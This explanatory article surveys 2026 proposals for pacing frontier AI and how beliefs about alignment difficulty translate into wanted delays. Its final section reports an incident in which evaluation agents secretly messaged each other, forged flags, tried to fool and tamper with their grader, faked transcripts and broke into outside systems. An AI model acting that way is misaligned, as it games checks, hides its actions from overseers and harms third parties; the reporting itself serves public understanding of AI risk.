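# How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape views on how fast AI should advance

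## What are people disagreeing about when they argue over the pace of AI?

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly all mental work. The debate over the pace of AI is about how fast these companies should go. Many of the people in this debate already agree that the technology is dangerous. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating the date at which AIs above some level of capability arrive, which could involve anything from a two-month wait to a thirty-year stop.

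### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check its work. A modern AI's behaviour comes from automated training, not from code that engineers write line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody can set a goal by editing those numbers by hand. A system that behaves well in tests may have learned what its developers wanted, or it may have learned only how to do well in tests.

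With today's systems that ambiguity is mostly survivable. It might not be with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims could take control away from people permanently. (The word now has a looser official use in Washington. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order renaming AI in general "Super Intelligence", as Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported. In the debate over pace it keeps the narrow meaning.)

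Human-level AI, which lies between current systems and superintelligence, is about as good as top human experts, including at AI research. Skill at AI research matters because AI systems can use it to produce more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. This process ranges from using models for chores such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have done for years, to a model designing and training its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, places the company between these extremes, reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by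 the end of 2028.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it would take. In Axios's *First look*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said the group wants development to be spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### Why the time around human-level AI matters most

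A month of extra time is probably worth more at some stages of AI development than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. On this view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can see the real problems in current models. A 2023 post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, adds a political reason. Governments mostly regulate in response to things that have already happened, so extra time is more useful to them after powerful systems appear.

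Human-level systems could also do alignment research in very large numbers. The human-level stage may also be the last at which people can contain a system they do not trust. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes guarded data centres where other AIs and human monitors watch everything the systems do. It argues that, with enough care, this would contain AIs at the level of top human experts, though it would not contain a superintelligence.

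The most useful period for alignment work may also be the shortest. Once AI systems do most of the research, capabilities could advance as much in a few months as they did in several earlier years. This is why some people want to lengthen that period in particular.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about alignment, want development to stop before anyone builds an AI able to automate AI research. They agree that this stage is pivotal, and want to avoid it because such a system could set off gains that nobody controls.

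### Three families of proposal

A brief buffer is a wait of anywhere from weeks to a year or two at a set point in development. The current example is Amodei's waiting period, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones.

An adaptive slowdown usually lasts years and lets capabilities rise only as fast as evidence of safety allows. The most detailed version is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than forecasts. Under Plan A, the United States and China verify each other's compliance, raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, hold it for years at around the level of top human experts, and reach superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

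Under an indefinite halt, governments would stop the development of more capable AI and allow it again only once there is strong agreement that it is safe. MIRI's draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would have a coalition led by the US and China ban large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

These categories overlap. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and if the agency did so because of what it found in a model, the buffer would become an adaptive slowdown. At the other end, Scher and colleagues intend their halt to be temporary. Their suggested conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems and a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. Plan A is less tied to 2040 than its title suggests. Astral Codex Ten's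 writer, who contributed to the plan, would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if AIs that people had good reason to trust advised it.

People also don't always pick one family, and someone who asks for a short delay today may want a very long one overall. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They expect that to be too little, so they want governments to use the year to set up one of the two longer regimes.

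Proposals to slow AI differ in what would end the wait, as well as in how long it lasts. A buffer ends on a set date, an adaptive slowdown ends when there is enough evidence of safety, and a halt ends when there is something close to consensus. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to the adaptive approach because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, an adaptive slowdown that followed its own rule would be a halt for now. Westover expects the rule to be bent instead, making approval a formality.

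### Three estimates behind the proposals

The obvious possible source of the split is alignment difficulty, meaning how much research, of what kind and over how long, people would need before they could trust a superintelligent system. Higher estimates seem to favour longer delays, ranging from a brief buffer to a long slowdown or a halt.

Some of the main figures fit this pattern. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in a critical commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, does not think researchers will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the work.

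But MIRI's case also rests on uncertainty. Scher and colleagues call alignment "probably a difficult technical problem" and concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They argue that because experts disagree about the difficulty, governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately difficult could accept that argument. Believing that alignment is harder also doesn't always favor a longer slowdown. Someone who thinks the problem is so hard that no achievable slowdown would solve it has little reason, on alignment grounds, to prefer a slowdown of ten years to one of a single year.

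The second estimate is how much AI-assisted alignment research, in which AI systems do much or most of the work, could contribute. A high estimate seems to favour continuing to human-level AI, then slowing down and using the new systems to work on alignment, while a low estimate favours stopping earlier. Scher and colleagues give a low estimate, or at least refuse to rely on a high one. They argue that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use, and that developers may be unable to get honest work out of either.

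A high estimate of alignment difficulty doesn't settle how long a stop should last. If vast numbers of AIs can do decades of research in a few months, a buffer that short might be enough at the right moment. Plan A also relies on AIs to do the research, potentially billions of them, but gives them years, partly because people would first have to establish that the AIs were working in good faith.

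People also disagree about how long a slowdown would last before it collapsed or stopped working. Governments can leave treaties, a country can hide chips, and better training methods can make dangerous systems possible on smaller computers. Those who expect a slowdown to fail early seem to have reason to prefer a shorter one with as much research as possible, while those who expect it to last have room for a longer wait. Astral Codex Ten says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, and concludes that Plan A should get what it needs within a decade or two.

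The fear that a slowdown won't last can also lead people to favor a stricter one. Scher and colleagues worry that progress in training methods would undermine any limit on chips, so they would restrict the research itself, though they say they dislike this measure. A stricter regime may not last longer, however, since it gives its members more to resent.

### The level of risk and the value of extra time

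How dangerous AI is and how much to slow it down are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and thinks an extra year would lower it to 89%, while a second puts it at 20% and thinks the year would lower it to 10%. The second researcher is far more optimistic, but expects the extra year to reduce the risk by ten percentage points instead of one.

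Extra safety work can also reduce risk more when the danger is greater, as one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in takeoff. The policy lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another, compared with full-speed development. The reduction was 24 percentage points in the more dangerous case and 11 in the safer one, although the safer case lost a larger share of its risk. The policy doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so these reductions come from extra safety work rather than delay. They also depend on safety research being productive in both cases, which a deep pessimist about alignment would dispute.

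Someone's probability of doom, the number people in this field most often ask each other for, isn't enough to determine how fast they should want AI to advance. That also depends on how extra time would change the probability, including whether the first extra year would do most of the good, whether the fifth would still help, and whether extra time would help only beyond some threshold.

An extra year is useful only if someone can get it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by political will and gives the time available under each: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a single company can rely only on its own lead. (Greenblatt's Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's.) A person could therefore switch between these plans without changing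 their views on alignment.

People also disagree about how much time the United States could take on its own. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that an American pause could last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which leaves room for some slowing. These views are partly compatible, since one concerns a pause and the other a slowdown. But neither allows for close to the many years Lifland wants, so Lifland thinks a deal with China is likely necessary. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

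Amodei combines several of these questions when he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." "Infeasible" concerns whether more time is available. He gives three reasons that a pause is undesirable: the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that safe AI is possible. Only the last concerns alignment difficulty, so he could come to think alignment is much harder than he does now and still have two reasons to oppose a pause. He adds, though, that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

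## What paces are being proposed in 2026, and how much time would each buy?

Amodei argued for slowing AI down in two essays in the autumn of 2026, and the second proposed waits of 14 to 90 days. In September he wrote that two things had convinced him AI companies must slow down. One was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build the next generation. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The incident did little harm, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

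Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check what the other was doing. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else followed. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

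The employees' open letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei signed, gives no such figure. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and now has 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They don't say when anyone should use such tools, or for how long. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, is quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

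### The waiting period

In November Amodei outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI-driven research, and include further measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey them to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz approves of both positions.

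The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period. Amodei means it to prevent what he calls "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement with no people involved. During the wait, a company would have to use older models for capabilities research. The wording doesn't prohibit using the new model for alignment research, so for two or three months the company's alignment researchers could have better tools than its capabilities researchers. That advantage would not show up in any estimate of how long the wait delays superintelligence.

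Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised that figure to 85 km/h after the November essay.

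Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted to improve alignment and better secure the files that make up its models before training a stronger model. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

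To give a legal waiting period a clear starting point, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when a developer files a short digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. The wait could be ten days at first and later rise to 90, since some faults, such as those of agents acting in swarms or over long periods, take longer to surface. During the wait, staff could use the model only for safety testing, which is stricter than Amodei's rule, but they could keep training it. A ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused. The auditor could release a model early in an emergency, for instance to counter a harmful model already at large.

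### How much delay the short measures would cause

During a 60-day wait, the company continues its research with the best model it is still allowed to use. It loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it.

Suppose researchers would work *s* times as fast with a new model as with the old one. If they wait *L* days before using it, the work they do in that time would have taken *L*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays them by *L*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays them by between five and six days. If it would double their speed, the delay is 30 days. However good the new model is, the delay can't be longer than the wait itself. The total delay depends on how many new models arrive before superintelligence and on how much each would have sped up the work.

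The waiting period therefore slows research more as AI takes over the work. Using a slightly older model makes little difference while people do most of the research, but it becomes a serious handicap once AIs do nearly all of it and each model is a big advance on the last. Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that control the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland also used the Project's modelling but looked at two earlier milestones: when AI can fully automate AI research, and when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

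| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Based on Lifland's median estimates, the longer wait would also add very roughly one and a half to three months between those two milestones. Those months would be some of the most valuable to gain if human-level systems can help with alignment.

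The pretraining delay buys far less time. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so a run that begins in January can use what its researchers have learned since November. A six-week delay can therefore be a real sacrifice for a company in a close race but barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

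The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because both rely on the same group's modelling. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, both are wrong. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

Some of Lifland's assumptions favor the proposal. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027, within weeks of Amodei's essay, and that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait, and use all of them immediately. But the estimates cover only the waiting period. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, which could add a great deal of time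 or none, depending on how often officials did it.

Häggström estimated how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would buy without using a formal model. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and multiplied six by 14 to get 84 days. That is more than double Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumed, in the proposal's favour, that no progress happens during a wait. He still considered 84 days hopelessly small.

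None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year, and they conclude that his current proposals would not give him the time he wants. (They take no position on whether a year or two would be enough.) A longer waiting period might give him that time. They find that each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days, and by 2.1 days when it is 60. If this ratio keeps falling as the wait grows, a full year's delay would take a waiting period of at least six months. The AI Futures Project has floated a similar rule, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Amodei would let a qualified agency raise the period "substantially", so a waiting period could perhaps produce the extra year if it were two or three times as long as the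 one he has suggested starting with.

### OpenAI's limit on pretraining

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that would last until researchers reach a goal, rather than until a set date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

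Based on recent trends, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithms are natural), though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well at around the same time, partly because models will recognise tests more often.

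So he proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that all developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that companies now use to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The wait could be short or last for years, depending on how quickly researchers found a successor. That uncertainty makes the proposal more like an adaptive slowdown than like Amodei's fixed number of days.

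A limit shared by several companies needs a measure that works the same way for all of them, but perplexity depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second model's total uncertainty is the same but averaged over more tokens. When the first model's log-perplexity is 0.91, the second's is 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached the danger zone.

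In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also make honest changes to how they train models, such as having them predict several tokens at once, and these could make it unclear what a perplexity score means.

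Even if everyone complied, the limit might not gain much time by itself. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for companies to fully automate AI research through later stages of training, which a perplexity limit would not restrict. The resulting AIs could probably build smarter ones despite the limit. The limit also risks creating an overhang, a build-up of unused chips or methods during a pause that allows a sudden jump when it ends. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that their companies had promised not to use in full. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, capabilities could quickly rise to near where they would have been without it.

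Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway. They note that waiting periods and caps on computing power also create overhangs, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later speedup outweighs the time initially gained. They would like OpenAI to add limits on the discovery of new methods and to say who would judge whether a company had exceeded the limit.

### Plan A's ten years

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, takes much longer. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years after the deal between the United States and China. The two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, which reaches human-level AI after about five years. They then keep the limit there for several years, roughly half the total time, to work on alignment.

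Moving a ceiling gradually is difficult because better training methods can raise capabilities without new chips. In the scenario, the governments hold back improvements in methods, and most of the progress comes from adding computing power. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but a better method can leak and may run on hardware that nobody is monitoring.

Readers of the announcement disputed this choice. One preferred to severely restrict the supply of computing power and let methods improve, and thought this alone would buy 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another wanted to forbid researchers from sharing new methods, and complained that Plan A would instead require ideas to be fully transparent to the public. One of the plan's authors was open to tighter restrictions if the political will appeared, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge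 AI risks and companies' safety claims.

Gould and Bostock's 126 days is an estimate of what would follow from a particular rule, while Plan A's ten years is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project chose 2040 and worked out what governments would have to do to get there. Plan A would buy those ten years only if the deal holds.

### Plan S and MIRI's agreement

The AI Futures Project offers Plan S, the halt, as an alternative branch of the scenario. One author says it is less detailed than Plan A and ends without a definite outcome, but that it "might even be better than Plan A". One aim mentioned in the discussion of the announcement was to buy more than 25 years. MIRI's draft agreement gives much more detailed terms.

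Scher and colleagues propose limiting the amount of computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They would prefer to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

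The upper limit is lower than the training compute companies were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August of that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing stronger models, because many are already public and nobody can recall them. But they could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train those models further.

To prevent secret training, governments would have 120 days to move AI chips into declared facilities. This would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so reaching the 10²⁴ limit on an undeclared set of that size would take almost two years.

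Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without asking permission. The agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or that could help people evade inspection. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

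An Executive Council would decide when to loosen the rules. Its first members would be the United States and China, and others could join. The council could act only by consensus, so neither country could end the halt under the agreement's rules while the other objected. Each member could also veto changes proposed by the agreement's technical staff, which would make the rules harder to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could lower the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

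Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a government with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware by military force. The draft allows this even against countries that never signed.

Scher and colleagues don't specify exactly what would justify resuming development. They suggest a proven field of alignment research, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might also insist on answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. So even if researchers solved alignment in five years, the halt could last many more years while the two governments decided who should control a superintelligence and how everyone else would make a living.

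The halt could also end before anyone had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day suspect that a hidden project is nearing superintelligence. The leaders would then have to weigh the danger of letting it finish first against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

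## How hard is alignment thought to be, and how does that become an amount of time?

Two people who both call alignment very hard may be thinking of problems that would take very different amounts of time to solve. One may mean a huge amount of work that more researchers could finish quickly. The other may mean a few steps that nobody can speed up, or a problem that people must solve on the first try.

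### From difficulty to years

A large amount of alignment work is only a weak reason to slow AI down if the work can be done in parallel. If alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years and no step depends on another, 100 researchers finish in ten years and 1,000 finish in one. A problem like that is a good reason to hire, or to move staff and chips from capabilities to safety.

Research rarely divides so neatly, because people usually need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose the work takes *W* researcher-years, and *S* of those have to happen one after another. Then *N* researchers need about *S* + (*W* − *S*)/*N* years. If *W* is still 1,000 and *S* is 10, then 100 researchers need about 20 years, 1,000 need about 11, and 10,000 still need slightly more than 10. Nobody knows what *S* is for alignment, but someone who thinks it is large has a strong reason to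 want more calendar time, which money can't replace. AIs that work faster than people might shrink *S*, except for the part spent waiting for models to train.

It also matters which models researchers need to study. Amodei calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests that researchers could do useful work on them for quite a while. But the faults that matter most may appear only in systems that can outwit their testers. If the problem needs four years of work and current models allow only the first year of it, a four-year pause today would leave three years of work undone.

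The time needed also depends on whether people can correct their mistakes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that, for early human-level systems, developers could manage without solving alignment if they got good at catching and fixing misalignment. Suppose each attempt to align a new model takes six months and has a one-in-four chance of working. If developers can notice a failure and try again, they need four attempts on average, or two years. If a failure would let the system escape their control for good, they get only one attempt and must do any work that might improve the odds beforehand.

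Finally, someone has to be able to tell when the problem is solved. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but good test scores aren't enough to show that a model is aligned. Developing a method that works could take two years, and confirming that it works could take another five. If no available evidence would count as success, an adaptive slowdown becomes a halt, even if the underlying problem was easy.

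### The range of estimates

In 2023 Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard AI safety might be. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to warn the world so that it could stop anyone from building one. The company said it didn't know which scenario was true. Roughly speaking, the optimistic scenario requires no extra time for safety work, the intermediate one requires some, and in the pessimistic one no amount would be enough.

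A person's view of today's models doesn't determine which scenario they expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. He posted this eight months before the worst alignment failure that any company has made public, but his worry didn't depend on current models behaving badly.

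Among people who want some slowing, the two best-known estimates of how much extra time alignment needs are Amodei's year or two and the AI Futures Project's many years. Both could be right, because Amodei has in mind a great reduction in the risk, while Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is asking what would make it very small. Cutting a risk from 40% to 15%, for example, would be a great reduction, but 15% would still be far from very small.

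Lifland and Amodei do disagree about Amodei's later claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei says little about international coordination in that essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Amodei never says this explicitly. Lifland also asks for more certainty. The AI Futures Project wants nobody to build an AI that could end human control until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. Part of the gap between the two estimates may therefore reflect how sure each side wants to be rather than how much work each expects. The ten years in Plan A are the closest the AI Futures Project comes to putting a number on "many".

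MIRI's researchers think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment at all, and that view is hard to turn into a number of years. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, doubling its time doesn't double its progress. People would first need to find a better direction, and nobody can say how long that would take. This helps explain why the MIRI draft treaty has conditions for ending a halt but no date. Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that about five years might reduce the risk substantially, which implies that they expect limited time to help.

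### One researcher's curve of risk against time

Few people in this debate pair a probability with an amount of time. Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, did so in October 2025 for a set of plans, each suited to a different level of political will.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | about 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
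| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company will spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from above | almost none | Getting research out of AIs with limited computing power, and preparing for a plausibly safe handoff |
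| E | Almost nobody is making an effort | none | Trying to create more political will |

A handoff here means giving AIs the work of making later AIs safe. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

The difference between those two is 68 percentage points, or just under seven points for each of the ten years. That average is of little use for judging whether a short buffer would help. If half of the reduction came in the first year, that year would account for 34 points and each later year for fewer than four. If people needed several years to learn anything useful, the first year would contribute almost nothing. Greenblatt advises working mainly on improving Plans C and D, where people have months at most. That advice fits a large early reduction, but it would also make sense if Plans A and B were unlikely to happen.

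Time explains only part of the 68-point difference. Plans D and E differ in whether anyone uses the time available, which is about the same in both. A world that manages ten years of international cooperation probably also has governments that take the danger seriously and companies that guard their models well. Giving a careless company ten more years would not bring its risk down to 7%. Greenblatt expects a 7% risk to remain after a decade of serious work, so someone who insists on a very small risk might want more than ten years.

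The time available under Plan C depends on how far ahead the safety-minded companies are. In *Against SURA*, an essay against demanding that such companies stop on their own, Alexander (2026) argues that if two of them are two months ahead of everyone else, they can agree to pause together for two months. He says they should do so at the last possible moment, when they have the most advanced AIs to help with the research. He calls this a dangerous plan that may be the best one left if governments can't agree on a pause. Even a two-month lead may be optimistic. In November, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would probably end up with a lead of less than a month.

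### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most important new evidence of 2026 came from an accident. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task an AI agent gets software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution.

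Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some that were stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave each other messages in the system they installed software from. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company on behalf of the evaluator METR and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

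Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one an agent had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of this trick. None of this helped, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

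OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but its explanation also contains several reasons for optimism. The company identified four faults: cheating for reward, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It can train against each, for instance by rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop. It had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives customers. When OpenAI repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Some agents had also looked at the message board, judged the attack unethical and left.

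All this suggests that companies can fix the problem in months if they take more care. OpenAI took some time over the problem, pausing reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model tries things and a grader rewards what works. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Pessimists think the same facts bear out their forecasts. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels at once than he had thought possible. The training history supports him. During a run that helped produce the main model involved, agents increasingly tried to probe off-limits systems and communicated in secret, and OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing. One OpenAI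 team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what the messages meant, and the alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, six days after the agents began a second attack on OpenAI's own systems.

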